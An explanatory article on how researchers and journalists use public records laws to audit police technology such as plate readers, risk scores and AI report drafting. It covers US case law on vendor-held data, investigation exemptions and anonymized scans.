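# Auditing police algorithms through public records requests

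## Public records laws, police software and the meaning of an audit

A public records request is a demand, under a freedom-of-information or open records law, for documents or data that a government body holds. Journalists, academics and civil liberties groups use these requests to examine the software that police, prosecutors and courts rely on. They use the released files to try to work out what an agency bought, what the software produced, how officers used its output and whether its predictions came true. Most of the case law is American, but the research is less concentrated in the United States. Luscombe and Walby (2020), in *Policing Studies and the Use of Freedom of Information Requests*, reviewed two decades of research on policing in three countries and found 48 studies whose authors had filed their own requests, of which 20 were from Canada, 20 from the United Kingdom and 8 from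 the United States.

Other routes to this information are weak. The US Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and an officer who needs a warrant has to explain the search to a judge. But courts have consistently held that photographing the plates of passing cars is not a search, so no judge reviews the practice in advance. Drivers may never learn that police tracked them unless a prosecutor uses the data against them. In *Visible Policing*, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues that lawsuits over records have partly filled this gap. Technology that makes policing harder to see also produces vendor proposals, contracts, training manuals and large amounts of data, and people can obtain much of this through records laws. Bloch-Wehba concedes there is little evidence that open-government laws improve government in general.

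### From letter to lawsuit

Congress passed the federal Freedom of Information Act in 1966, and many states patterned their own laws on it. The federal act covers only federal agencies, such as the FBI. City police departments and county sheriffs are subject to their own state's public records law. (In England and Wales, a single national act covers every police force.) The differences between states matter in practice. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe sending 819 requests across all fifty states to test software that hides race in police reports. The requests were for similar records, usually every report of an assault on a single day. The researchers received 4,879 reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. The other eight states prohibited the release of such records.

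A request starts with a letter or a web form. Under the federal act, now part of the U.S. Code, any person may ask for records, and the letter need only "reasonably describe" them. Describing data takes some research. According to MuckRock, a website that helps people file requests, three reporters asked more than fifty police and sheriff's departments for data on "nonfatal shootings", then learned that many departments had no such category. The reporters had to request data on murders, robberies and assaults instead and pick out the shootings by weapon and injury. One of them, Sarah Ryley, now advises people to ask for every non-exempt field, the identifiers that link one table to another, and the database's documentation. Tone also seems to matter. In a 2010 experiment, David Cuillier compared friendly letters with letters that threatened legal action. Agencies answered the threatening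 letters more often, faster and with lower copying fees, though staff gave more help to the friendly writers.

The agency then searches its files. If the requester sues over an inadequate search, the agency has to show that it made a good-faith effort using methods that could reasonably be expected to find the records, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *Freedom of Information Act*. Federal agencies have 20 working days to decide whether they will comply, plus ten more in unusual circumstances such as a very large request. Their first reply need not include any records and only has to indicate what they will release and which exemptions they will invoke, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. Agencies rarely meet the deadline, and the Media Law Resource Center (2023) describes waits of months for a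 basic determination as not uncommon. Once the deadline has passed, the requester can go straight to court.

An agency may release the whole record, part of it or nothing. An exemption is a ground in the law that allows or requires an agency to withhold a record. The federal act has nine, including personal privacy, trade secrets and, most important for police files, records compiled for law enforcement purposes. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must remove that part, a step known as redaction, and release the rest. It must also mark how much it deleted and under which exemption, unless the marking would itself do harm. Researchers can see from these marks what is missing but can't recover it, and the loss can be large. Walia and colleagues set aside reports that agencies had already masked, along with those whose narratives were too short to be useful, which left 1,067 documents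 for their main test.

A requester who receives a refusal can appeal to the head of the agency, which must allow at least 90 days for the appeal and decide it within 20 working days. The requester can then sue. A federal judge reviews the refusal afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and can order the government to pay the legal fees of a requester who substantially wins. Lawsuits sometimes succeed where requests have failed. According to MuckRock, the independent journalist Brandon Smith sued Chicago with a four-page complaint and won the dashcam footage of a police officer killing the teenager Laquan McDonald. More than a dozen established journalists had tried and failed to get the footage.

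A request can fail because of cost or staff time before any exemption comes up. Under British law, an agency may refuse when finding the information would cost too much. Luscombe and Walby cite a study that asked 50 British police jurisdictions about their use of force. Of the 47 that responded, only 10 supplied complete data, and most of the others sent partial figures or refused because of time and cost. Researchers comparing police forces should expect gaps of that size.

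### Who has to justify a refusal

In court the burden of proof falls on the agency, because it has read the record and the requester has not. In ordinary civil litigation, the person who sues must prove the case. To withhold information under the federal act, an agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest that the exemption protects, unless another law forbids release.

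Judges have also traditionally read exemptions narrowly, because a generous reading would leave little of the general rule of disclosure. At the federal level, the U.S. Supreme Court weakened this principle in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had requested each store's annual food stamp revenue. Several appeals courts allowed agencies to withhold business information as "confidential" only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it does not appear in the statute. The majority also declined to keep the test on the ground that exemptions should be narrow, writing that it had "no license to give statutory exemptions anything but a fair reading" (quoted by the law firm Akin Gump). Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* reports that the three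 justices who dissented in part thought the majority was rejecting the Court's own earlier statements.

The federal ruling matters less for police software because state law governs most police departments. California's voters put the older principle into the state constitution, which requires any rule to be "narrowly construed if it limits the right of access". The state's Supreme Court quotes this clause in an opinion published by California Courts. A California judge deciding a close case about a police database therefore applies a rule more favorable to access than a federal judge does.

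### The software

Plate readers are cameras, often at intersections or on patrol cars, that photograph passing vehicles and record each plate number, time and location in a searchable database. The system checks each plate against a "hot list" of vehicles linked to crime, and the accumulated records can show where a car has been. In 2015, the news site Ars Technica obtained 4.6 million of these records from the Oakland police through a California public records request.

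Place-based prediction software, such as PredPol, forecasts where crime will occur in a given period. Critics object that such programs learn from police records and so, in the words of *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), predict "where police are most likely to detect future crime." Risk scores instead estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again, miss court or be involved in violence. Courts have used one called COMPAS, and Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of residents whom an algorithm linked to shootings.

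Social media monitoring tools scan posts for chosen words, places or accounts and flag some of them for an officer to read. Face recognition compares a face in a photograph or video frame with a database of known faces and returns likely matches. Gunshot detection systems, the best known of which is ShotSpotter, use networks of microphones to pick out bangs that sound like gunfire, estimate where they came from and alert the police. The newest of these tools, AI report drafting, uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft of the written report, which the officer then edits and signs.

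### What an audit tests

An audit tests a system against a stated question. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of DNA-matching software, quotes a fuller definition, in which an audit is an independent assessment against "articulated expectations", with accountability as the aim. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, requiring auditors to apply standard, publicly accessible criteria and have no conflict of interest. Both definitions help prevent audits so vague that no system could fail them, which would give bad systems false credibility.

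An audit's result can depend on the question it asks. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from reports with names and explicit mentions of race and skin color removed. Walia and colleagues tested a program that removes this information and found that it nearly always follows the state's rule, with 3.3% of narratives still containing something it should have taken out. They also found that following the rule does not fully hide race, because other details, such as locations, still helped to predict the arrested person's race. Removing those details as well eliminated 43.1% of the remaining predictive signal. The researchers built the program themselves, so under the stricter definition of an audit, their study is validation by a developer rather than an independent audit.

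Records requests support four kinds of audit, which differ in the evidence they use.

A document audit uses contracts, manuals, policies and validation studies to establish what an agency bought, what rules it set for officers and whether anyone tested the product. In early 2025 Walia and colleagues sought such records on how California's 58 counties were carrying out the new charging rule. Offices in 29 counties reported using the researchers' program, 17 reported an alternative, five said they were not complying with the law and seven never answered. Documents are the easiest evidence to interpret, but they record what officials intended or noticed. Offices that used the program said removal was incomplete in about 0.7% of reports, well below the 3.3% in the researchers' own test. The comparison is rough because the reports and measures differed, but a lower rate is to be expected when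 staff count only the errors they happen to see.

A result log is a file listing what the software returned or flagged, with times and other details. An auditor can use it to count how many alerts were related to crime, or to see which neighborhoods and words triggered them. The log usually doesn't show what the software missed.

Use logs show which officers searched, when, and for what stated reason, so auditing them tests the officers more than the software. Even if a plate reader reads every plate correctly, an officer could abuse it by looking up a former partner, and only the use log would give any hint of it.

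An outcome audit, the most demanding kind, compares scores or predictions with what later happened. One study of Chicago's heat list found that being on it correlated with arrest for a shooting but, contrary to the department's claim, not with being shot. Such audits usually need individual records, the data agencies are most reluctant to release. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two prediction models, one of them for reoffending, and found that trimming and anonymising individual records could introduce enough error to make comparisons between groups unreliable.

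None of the four requires source code, the program's written instructions, and requesters rarely get it. Many agencies license their software from a vendor that builds or hosts it. In the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, Bloch-Wehba explains that the federal act covers only records that an agency controls, and that the vendor often keeps control of the code. Even when the agency controls the code, the vendor may claim that it is a trade secret. Requesters have occasionally succeeded, as when public interest litigants obtained a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to set greenhouse gas policy.

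Source code also gives an auditor limited information. In a machine-learning system, much of the behavior comes from the training data, and no code will show how officers respond to an alert. Outputs are often enough to expose a fault. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in several fields, only a small share of them in policing. Among the resolved cases, challengers who had seen outputs or overall patterns, but not the system's inputs or logic, won 56 of 58. In one, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law used patterns across applicants to show that a company's hiring software was filtering out older people. This win rate surely overstates how well the approach works, since weak complaints seldom become lawsuits. Stewart also coded all the cases alone.

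Patterns across many people are less useful to someone who disputes a single score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant could not verify the COMPAS score the court considered. The state's Supreme Court acknowledged the problem but upheld the use of the score.

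## What counts as a record when the software belongs to a vendor

A public records request covers only material that already exists, that the agency holds or controls, and that nobody has deleted. These limits are fairly easy to apply to paper files, but harder to apply when a police department rents access to a vendor's website, where data appear only after an officer runs a search, and the vendor deletes them on a schedule. The agency can then argue that it has no record to release, without having to claim an exemption.

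### Searching a database or creating a record

Records laws give people access to existing documents but do not oblige an agency to write new ones, answer questions or do research for a requester. An auditor can ask for a department's file of gunshot alerts, but if the department hasn't counted how many alerts led to an arrest, it can decline to do so. Most auditors can accept this rule because they would rather do the analysis themselves. It becomes a serious obstacle when an agency treats the search itself as creating a record.

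Police in Boulder, Colorado, took that position about their plate readers. Flock Safety cameras at 31 city intersections photograph every passing vehicle, and the company stores the images for 30 days, according to the Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). In December 2025 William Freeman, who works in the city, asked the police for all stored images of his own car, with dates, times and locations. He asked only for the raw images and, if some belonged to an open case, for whatever the police could separate from it. The records supervisor replied that the search would violate department policy and the city's contract with Flock. She later said she was not denying the request, because "the City does not possess responsive documents" and would have to search the Flock system for his plate to answer him.

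Freeman and another driver sued in May 2026, and the city asked the judge, Michael Kotlarczyk, to dismiss the case. Its lawyer relied on a 1999 Colorado Supreme Court decision, *Office of the State Court Administrator v. Background Information Services*, which held that criminal justice agencies need not "manipulate data" to satisfy a requester. Kotlarczyk refused to dismiss the case on November 18, 2026. He wrote that the request in the 1999 case would have forced an agency to build a new database with the confidential information removed, whereas Freeman "sought to search a database, not create one," and the images he wanted already existed. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Judge* (2026), Kotlarczyk added that under the city's theory the police would hardly ever have to release anything stored in a database. He compared a database search to pulling papers from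 several folders.

The comparison fits Freeman's request well, since one search by plate number returns finished images. It may be less useful to an auditor who wants every alert from a year with the names and addresses removed, which looks more like the 1999 request. The outcome could depend on whether a judge treats removing a column as redaction, which the law requires, or as creating a new database.

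The case is at an early stage. Kotlarczyk was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that the plaintiffs' facts were true and decided only whether they would support a legal claim. He did not order the city to hand over any images, and he left open the drivers' other claim, that the cameras violate the state constitution. New evidence is unlikely to change his reading of the records law, because it depends mostly on the statute and the city's own letters, but an appeals court could overturn it.

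### Data on the vendor's servers

Boulder also argued that its contract allowed it to use Flock's system only to gather evidence for lawful criminal investigations, which ruled out a search made at a driver's request. Kotlarczyk answered that a government body "may not, by contract, evade its statutory obligations," citing a 2020 decision of the state's appeals court. Colorado's criminal justice records law lists the reasons an agency may refuse access, and a contract with a vendor is not one of them.

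The restriction may also have affected officers less than it affected Freeman. According to the complaint, any Boulder officer could search the database without a warrant, a supervisor's approval or a documented reason. Other cities have avoided the conflict in their contracts. Under its agreement with Flock, the city of Everett, Washington, does not have to withhold material that its clerk or attorney considers subject to disclosure under state law.

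Washington's courts have dealt with the custody question more often than Colorado's, largely because one man, Jose Rodriguez, asked several cities for short periods of Flock images. In spring 2025 he requested one hour of footage from Stanwood and half an hour from Sedro-Woolley. The cities went to court, asking a judge in Skagit County to declare that the images were not public records, or at least were exempt. Washington's law covers information "prepared, owned, used, or retained" by an agency. According to The Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025), the cities argued that images on Flock's servers met none of these tests until an officer downloaded them, and that downloading them only to answer a request would create a new record.

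Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski ruled against them in November 2025. She reasoned that the cities had paid for the images and used the system for police work, and that otherwise "the cities would not be paying to have it." She wrote in her ruling, quoted in 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records That Can Be Requested*, that an agency "does not have to possess a record" for the law to cover it. She also found that the state's exemption for intelligence information did not apply, because the images were not related to a specific case.

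The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Sedro-Woolley's contract gave the city all right, title and interest in the footage. It also warns that if the cities had won, police could have put all their data out of the public's reach by moving it to private servers. That risk is probably the best argument for Neidzwski's result, since where a vendor stores a file has nothing to do with whether the public should see it.

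Other Washington judges split. In December 2025 a Pierce County judge held that Flock records an agency has not kept are "transitory" and exempt. In February 2026 Judge Joseph Wilson of Snohomish County sided with Rodriguez against Everett, according to The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026). Everett's lawyer argued, reasonably, that being able to log in to a database does not make its entire contents the city's records, since police can log in to many. Wilson answered that Everett had chosen where to put these cameras and meant to conduct city business there. His reasoning would cover a city's own cameras but probably not images that another city's cameras supply through Flock's network.

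None of these rulings settled the law. A superior court decision binds only the parties, so even another judge in the same court may decide differently, according to *PRA 2025* (2026) by Sarah Doar, a legal consultant at MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments.

The rulings also changed what police collected. Redmond and Skamania County switched off their cameras after the Skagit decision, according to GeekWire's *Washington state cities turn off license plate reader cameras amid ruling*. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Skamania sheriff's office said "allowing access to anyone" threatened public safety. Everett's lawyer later warned in court that a stalker could use records requests to learn a victim's routine.

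The state legislature then exempted plate-reader data from Washington's records law in the Driver Privacy Act, which the governor signed on March 30, 2026. Everett settled with Rodriguez for $25,000, and Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley asked to drop their appeal, according to The Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026). Under the City of Everett's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Rodriguez gave up all his claims over earlier requests but can still file new ones. Washington therefore has no appeals court decision on whether images on a vendor's servers are public records, and the question could come up again with another product that stores police data in the cloud.

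The act's effect on requests already waiting is less clear. In MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* (2026), Doar argues that the act covers them. Washington's Supreme Court has held that filing a request creates no vested right to the records, and the act bars "disclosure," which has not yet happened while a request is pending. A Skagit judge held instead that Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley must still fulfill the earlier request, according to *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*, Stop Flock's summary of a local newspaper report.

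The act still permits the use of plate-reader data for bona fide research if the data contain nothing that identifies individuals. Doar thinks an agency must redact a plate number from an email or report rather than withhold the whole document. The exemption does not cover use logs, which the act calls "audit trail data," though agencies must redact identifying details such as plates. Before the act, these logs were subject to the same custody dispute as the images. Everett and Arlington refused to give The Herald their logs, saying they had never opened them on Flock's system, while five nearby cities released theirs.

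### Police reports without a first draft

Flock's images exist for a month, and the dispute is over who owns them. Some newer software may never save the record an auditor most needs. For example, an Electronic Frontier Foundation investigation published in July 2025 found that Draft One, a report-drafting tool sold by the body camera company Axon, did not store its first drafts. Once the officer had edited the text, copied it into the department's report system and closed the window, the original was gone. The department kept the footage and the finished report, but nothing that showed which sentences came from the software and which from the officer. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to spare police and prosecutors additional disclosure problems.

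California has since passed a law, signed in October 2025, that requires police agencies using AI to draft a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, and to disclose the use of AI in the report itself. Agencies may still withhold the drafts under an investigation exemption, but the drafts should at least exist. In Arizona, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in their written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

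The missing drafts matter because they are the only direct evidence of how often the software makes mistakes. After a microphone picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, a drafting program in Heber City, Utah, reported that an officer had turned into a frog. The public knows about this error because officers noticed it and talked about it. When an officer corrects a smaller error and no draft survives, nobody outside the department can count it. If the officer misses the error, it stays in the final report, where an auditor could find it only by comparing the report with the footage.

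Researchers have found indirect evidence instead. Techdirt, a technology news site, describes a study in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had access to Draft One. The criminologist Ian Adams compared the times at which officers started and filed their reports, and found that the software saved no time. Most officers believed it had made them faster, which is a good reason to prefer time stamps to staff surveys when both are available. In Lafayette, Indiana, *Forbes* used a records request to obtain officers' emails about Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names and addresses. Officers complained that it got names and plates wrong, and one wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. The emails came from officers who chose to complain, so they can show the kinds of error the product made but not how common the errors were. Axon responded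 that Lafayette had been testing an early version.

A vendor's default settings can also create records that nobody wanted. Doar describes joining a two-person online meeting that an AI assistant had already begun to transcribe. She turned the feature off, but the program still sent both participants a partial transcript and a summary. Agencies that buy such software should find out what it saves before switching it on, and requesters can ask for the settings.

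### Officials' prompts to chatbots

Officials also type questions into general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and both the questions and the replies may be records. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg writes in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that no court had published a decision on this question as of September 2026.

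Agencies have differed on whether to release their employees' conversations with chatbots. Reporters used Washington State's records law to obtain the chats of staff in two cities, and learned that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham to state officials had come word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas Department of Transportation also released many of its employees' conversations. But the US Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to release the prompts and replies it had used to make policy, citing the federal exemption that protects internal deliberations. Colorado Springs refused to give a television station its mayor's chats, on similar grounds and because it regarded them as work prepared for an elected official. None of these cases involved police, but the same question would arise if a detective asked a chatbot to summarize a witness statement.

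Zansberg argues that courts should treat chats as they have treated email and Google searches. A judge would first ask whether the chat is a public record, and then whether the agency has shown that an exemption applies. According to the summary of his article on Reason, prompts and replies used for public business should generally count as records. This seems right, and it would leave exemptions as the main dispute. The exemption for deliberations is meant to let officials give frank advice before a decision, so it fits a prompt in which an aide lays out policy options much better than one that asks for a friendlier press release.

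Zansberg also thinks the public is entitled to know the training data and programming behind a chatbot's replies, because they help determine what it writes. Requesters will probably have a harder time winning access to these. The Skagit ruling depended on the cities having paid for images generated for their benefit, but a chatbot company trains its model for all its customers, and a city with a subscription never receives the training data.

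The chats themselves are easier to obtain, if someone has kept them. Zansberg expects poor retention to be one of the main practical barriers, along with high costs and claims of privilege.

### Deletion before the agency answers

A retention period is how long an agency or its vendor keeps a type of record before destroying it. Short periods protect privacy, since a driver's movements from two years ago can't leak if nobody has them, but they also give requesters less time to ask for records. Flock's default is 30 days. A federal agency must answer a request within 20 working days, or four weeks. If a local department took that long, images that were only a few days old when the request arrived could be deleted before it answered.

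Rodriguez's requests show how much depends on what the agency does in the first few days. On May 29, 2025, he asked Everett for images from May 5, about six days before the system would erase them. Everett saved them immediately, according to his lawyer. Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley let the system delete theirs while their lawyers reviewed his requests. He won a ruling that the images were public records but received nothing. EFF considers the deletion a possible violation of Washington's records law. Even if a court enforces the original requests, the two cities probably have nothing left to hand over.

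The same thing may have happened in Boulder. Freeman filed his request on December 23, 2025, so the last image it covered would have expired around January 22, 2026. He sued in May. Unless the city made copies, a final judgment in his favor would help people who ask later but would not recover the images he asked for.

Delays can also lead to the loss of records that are kept much longer. Seattle's police worked on only one request at a time from any one person or outlet. *SPD’s Obstructive “Grouping” Policy “Violates the Public Records Act,” Judge Rules* (Barnett, 2026) reports that when *The Seattle Times* had seven pending, the department answered one and gave the other six a placeholder date of December 31. Each December, it routinely moved such dates forward a year without doing any work on the requests. In January 2026, a judge ruled that grouping requests this way violated the state's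 records law. By the time an agency answers a two-year-old request, plate images will be long gone, and logs that it keeps for a year may be gone too.

Requesters can reduce the risk by looking up the retention period before filing, asking for a narrow window of recent data, and stating in the letter that the agency should preserve the records until it has decided on the request. They can also file again each month, although in a department like Seattle's this would only lengthen the queue.

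Late requests yield fewer records, and those records are unrepresentative. After 30 days, the remaining images are mostly ones officers downloaded for a case, and Doar notes that police use little of what plate readers collect. An auditor who received only those images would find nearly every car connected to an investigation and could not tell how many other drivers the cameras had recorded.

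## When police data are part of a criminal investigation

Agencies can most easily refuse to release images that officers have saved for a case. They usually cite the investigation exemption, which covers records that police make or gather in investigations. Koningisor (2023), in *Police Secrecy Exceptionalism*, compared the public records statutes of all fifty states and concluded that this exemption is arguably the most powerful protection that legislatures give the police. New York City's police used it to reject 17% of the requests they received through MuckRock between 2010 and 2021.

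Automated systems make the exemption hard to apply. Officers later need only a few of the images a plate reader takes. An auditor can get nearly all the images if the exemption covers only those in a case file, but none if it covers every image because any of them might solve a crime. The outcome often depends on how a state has worded its exemption.

### How the wording differs

Two provisions of California's public records act protect records of police investigations, and the main ruling on how they apply to police software is the Supreme Court of California's *American Civil Liberties Union Foundation of Southern California v. Superior Court* (2017). The first provision protects "records of investigations" even when nobody was likely to face charges, so it can cover records of a traffic stop that ends without a ticket. The second protects "investigatory files" only if there is a "concrete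 and definite prospect of enforcement proceedings," so police have good reason to cite the first. Closing a case does not end the protection. According to Koningisor, California's courts have even let police withhold records that they created after an investigation had closed.

Exemption 7(A) of the federal Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold records compiled for law enforcement purposes only to the extent that release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings." The agency has to identify a current or expected proceeding and explain how release could interfere with it. To keep withholding the records after the last proceeding ends, the agency has to rely on other parts of Exemption 7, such as those for privacy and police techniques.

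About a dozen states have copied the federal phrase "compiled for law enforcement purposes," and courts in a handful of them presume that any record a police department withholds meets this condition. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether to presume this. The presumption makes it pointless for a requester to argue that the police collected the data for some other reason, such as managing parking. In states that have also copied the federal harm test, the requester can still argue that release would cause no harm.

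Koningisor lists Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Minnesota and Missouri among the states that protect only the records of active investigations. These laws suit auditors, who can usually wait for cases to close. A study of last year's gunshot alerts, for example, doesn't depend on open cases. But it can be hard to prove that a case is over. In Louisiana, an agency may withhold records only while criminal litigation is "pending" or "reasonably anticipated." Reporters asked for records on 43 patients who died in a New Orleans hospital during Hurricane Katrina. Although years had passed and a grand jury had declined to indict the only person prosecutors tried to charge, the court found that litigation was reasonably anticipated and let the agency withhold the records.

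Other states set no time limit, and Texas courts have let agencies withhold files from closed cases. After a gunman killed nineteen children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the city refused requests for records, arguing that the investigation would never end because no court could convict a dead suspect.

Legislatures and courts can also widen the exemption until it covers nearly everything. Kansas classes every body camera and dashboard recording as a criminal investigation record, whatever it shows. Indiana, Mississippi and Wyoming largely let the police decide whether to withhold investigative records. In 2021, Alabama's Supreme Court interpreted the state's exemption to cover evidence that existed before the investigation began, such as emergency calls and bystanders' videos. Under that reading, a license plate image from the day before a burglary would presumably become exempt as soon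 as a detective used it.

Oregon's exemption is easier to overcome. It covers "investigatory information compiled for criminal law purposes" unless "the public interest requires disclosure in the particular instance." The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) amends the list of exemptions but keeps this condition, a form of public-interest balancing, which weighs the harm of releasing a record against the public benefit. Police must also release arrest records and crime reports unless a specific investigation creates a clear need for delay, and they may delay release only as long as that need lasts.

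A requester in Oregon can use the value of an audit to open an exempt record, but California's balancing test lets an agency withhold a record that no other exemption covers. The agency must show that the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the interest in release. A requester in California may therefore have to defend the audit's value even after showing that the exemption for investigations doesn't apply, as in the Los Angeles case.

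### One week of license plates

In late summer 2012, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California and EFF sent nearly identical requests to the Los Angeles Police Department and the county sheriff. The two groups asked for all plate-reader data from one week that August, including the plate number, date, time and location of every scan. They also asked for policies and training manuals, which both agencies agreed to provide. They did not ask for the hot list or records of which plates had matched it.

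The police estimated that they recorded 1.2 million cars a week, and they kept the data for five years. The sheriff's department estimated 1.7 to 1.8 million plates a week and kept its data for two years. According to the ACLU and EFF, typically only about 0.2% of scans are connected to a suspected crime or a vehicle registration problem. At that rate, the week of data they requested would contain about 6,000 relevant scans out of roughly three million. The 0.2% was a general figure, not a count from Los Angeles, but the court accepted that most plates don't match the hot list.

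Both agencies refused to release the scans, calling them records of investigations, and a trial judge and then an appeals court agreed. The main precedent was the state Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Haynie v. Superior Court*. In that case, a neighbor had reported seeing men with guns get into a dark blue Ford van. A sheriff's deputy stopped a similar van five minutes later, and the driver, Elgin Haynie, later said the deputy had injured him. The department gave Haynie a summary and withheld its records. Haynie argued that the exemption for investigation records should not cover routine police work such as a traffic stop.

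The court ruled against him, reasoning that if routine records were open, witnesses might disappear or refuse to cooperate, suspects might flee or destroy evidence, and people might stop reporting suspicious activity. But it limited the exemption to inquiries meant to determine whether a violation of law "may occur or has occurred," along with any follow-up on the violation itself. The exemption does not cover records of officers questioning people for other reasons, such as public safety.

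The Los Angeles agencies cited a dictionary that defines "investigate" as "make an official inquiry." They argued that every scan is therefore an investigation, because the system checks each plate against the hot list. The argument was reasonable, and two courts had accepted its conclusion. In August 2017 the state Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, holding that the scans were not part of a "targeted inquiry into any particular crime or crimes." The agencies collected the scans in bulk and expected the vast majority to be useless to the police.

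One of the court's reasons was that the statute requires police to release the names and addresses of people involved in "the incident" even when the rest of the record is exempt. The court thought this wording showed that legislators had in mind the investigation of a single event, not of thousands of people at once.

The court also relied on the exemption's purpose. In *Haynie* it was protecting choices, such as an informant's decision to come forward or an investigator's decision to focus on one person. Scans of every passing car reveal few such choices. The court acknowledged that the scans might show police collecting more data in some neighborhoods than in others, but thought this unlikely to damage law enforcement. This point is especially useful to auditors, who often want to measure differences between neighborhoods.

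The court also considered a hypothetical department that cut its hot list to a single plate and then scanned every car in Los Angeles. Under the agencies' argument, the department could call the whole collection an investigation of that one plate, because police had a crime in mind when they collected the data. The court doubted that the legislature had intended the exemption to stretch that far. Finally, it relied on the clause in California's constitution that requires a narrow reading of exemptions, which it called perhaps the most critical point.

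The ruling's reach is limited because it relied on that clause. A court in a state without one could use the dictionary definition instead. Some of the reasoning does apply in other states, though. The Skagit County ruling on Flock images made a similar distinction under Washington's intelligence exemption.

### Searching the database does not make it exempt

Detectives investigating a new case search the database of old scans for a car's past locations. The trial judge thought that such a search could turn an ordinary scan into evidence at any time, and concluded that separating exempt scans from the rest was "virtually impossible."

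The Supreme Court answered that a scan remains a product of bulk collection even if a later search finds it. Someone reading the database cannot tell which rows a detective looked up, so the search does not add to the harms that concerned the court in *Haynie*. The opposite rule would also be easy to abuse. Each search compares its target with every row, so an agency could exempt the entire database by running a single search.

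The court added that an agency may withhold only what is exempt now, not what might become exempt later. This should help auditors with many kinds of police data, since almost any file could in theory become evidence.

The court declined, however, to decide whether a scan that becomes part of a more targeted investigation could count as part of an investigatory file. If a detective copies three plate images into a murder file, the police may well be able to withhold that file, but nothing in the ruling suggests that this would let them withhold the rows that remain in the database.

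### Privacy and the anonymized scans

The ACLU and EFF, which had wanted the raw data partly to show how much plate readers reveal about drivers, still did not get it. The court applied the balancing test and found that privacy clearly outweighed the public interest in releasing unaltered scans, because the data would show where people were at particular times, and so where they might live, work or often go.

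The Supreme Court treated anonymized scans differently. The trial judge had assumed that replacing each plate number with a random one would be workable and cheap, but had still refused to order it because a criminal might use the scans to work out where police patrol. The Supreme Court found too little evidence for this. Scans from cameras on poles would not show patrol routes. For cameras on cars, the locations from one past week are a poor guide to where an officer will be at a given moment, since police don't patrol on a fixed timetable. Sergeant Daniel Gomez, the police officer who raised the concern, had also said that a private person would have only the plate-reader data, whereas police can check it against other sources. The court wrote that "vague safety concerns" cannot defeat the public's right of access.

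The requesters had proposed several ways to protect drivers, and each would support a different audit. The first would replace each plate with its own fictional number, so an auditor could see whether the cameras record the same car repeatedly. But if plate 1111111 appears outside an office building by day and an apartment building at night, someone might work out who drives the car and then follow it through the rest of the data. Another option is to release two files, one with the number of times each plate was scanned and one with the time and place of every scan but no plates. This would be enough to compare neighborhoods and would make individual cars much harder to trace. The requesters also suggested blurring the dates and times to produce a "heat map" of the week's scans, which would conceal patrol routes as well.

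The court also thought the work might be easy. The requesters said exporting the data to a spreadsheet took two clicks, and the court observed that deleting columns or randomizing numbers "would seem to impose little burden," even if the police system had no built-in function for it. The court treated deleting a column as a way to redact an existing record. This reasoning would not bind a Colorado judge, but it could help one decide whether a request like this requires a new database.

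The Supreme Court left the final balancing to the trial court, which was to consider how well the anonymizing methods worked and what they would cost. The case then ended in a settlement, which *Electronic Frontier Foundation and American Civil Liberties Union gain access* (Holmes, 2019) dates to October 3, 2019. Seven years after the first request, the agencies agreed to hand over one week of scans with identifying details removed, nearly three million data points according to EFF. A settlement binds only its parties, so this one does not establish how much anonymizing is enough for other departments.

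Later requesters have still used the ruling. Calacci cited it in *ALPR Data (Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department)*, a MuckRock request that asked the sheriff for every scan on the department's servers, with the plate numbers anonymized. A request of that size is harder to justify than one for a single week. The longer an agency can follow a fictional plate number, the easier it becomes to guess the driver, and the more privacy weighs against disclosure.

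### Records that are closer to a case

The court admitted that separating a traditional investigation from bulk collection may not always be easy. Its reasoning suggests asking whether someone singled out a person or event because of a suspected crime, and whether releasing the record would reveal that choice. Four kinds of records that auditors often want are harder to classify than raw scans.

Some scans are of plates that matched the hot list. The ACLU and EFF conceded in the trial court that the exemption protects these scans, so the Supreme Court never had to rule on them. The agencies' best argument for withholding them is that a match reveals which car the police want, and a suspect who learned this could abandon the car or leave town. That is persuasive while the case is open, but it applies more to the match than to the scan. If police released a full week of anonymized scans with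 no column marking the matches, a suspect would learn nothing from them. An auditor who wants to know how often the cameras find anything needs only the number of matches for each camera or neighborhood, and a total seems unlikely to alert anyone.

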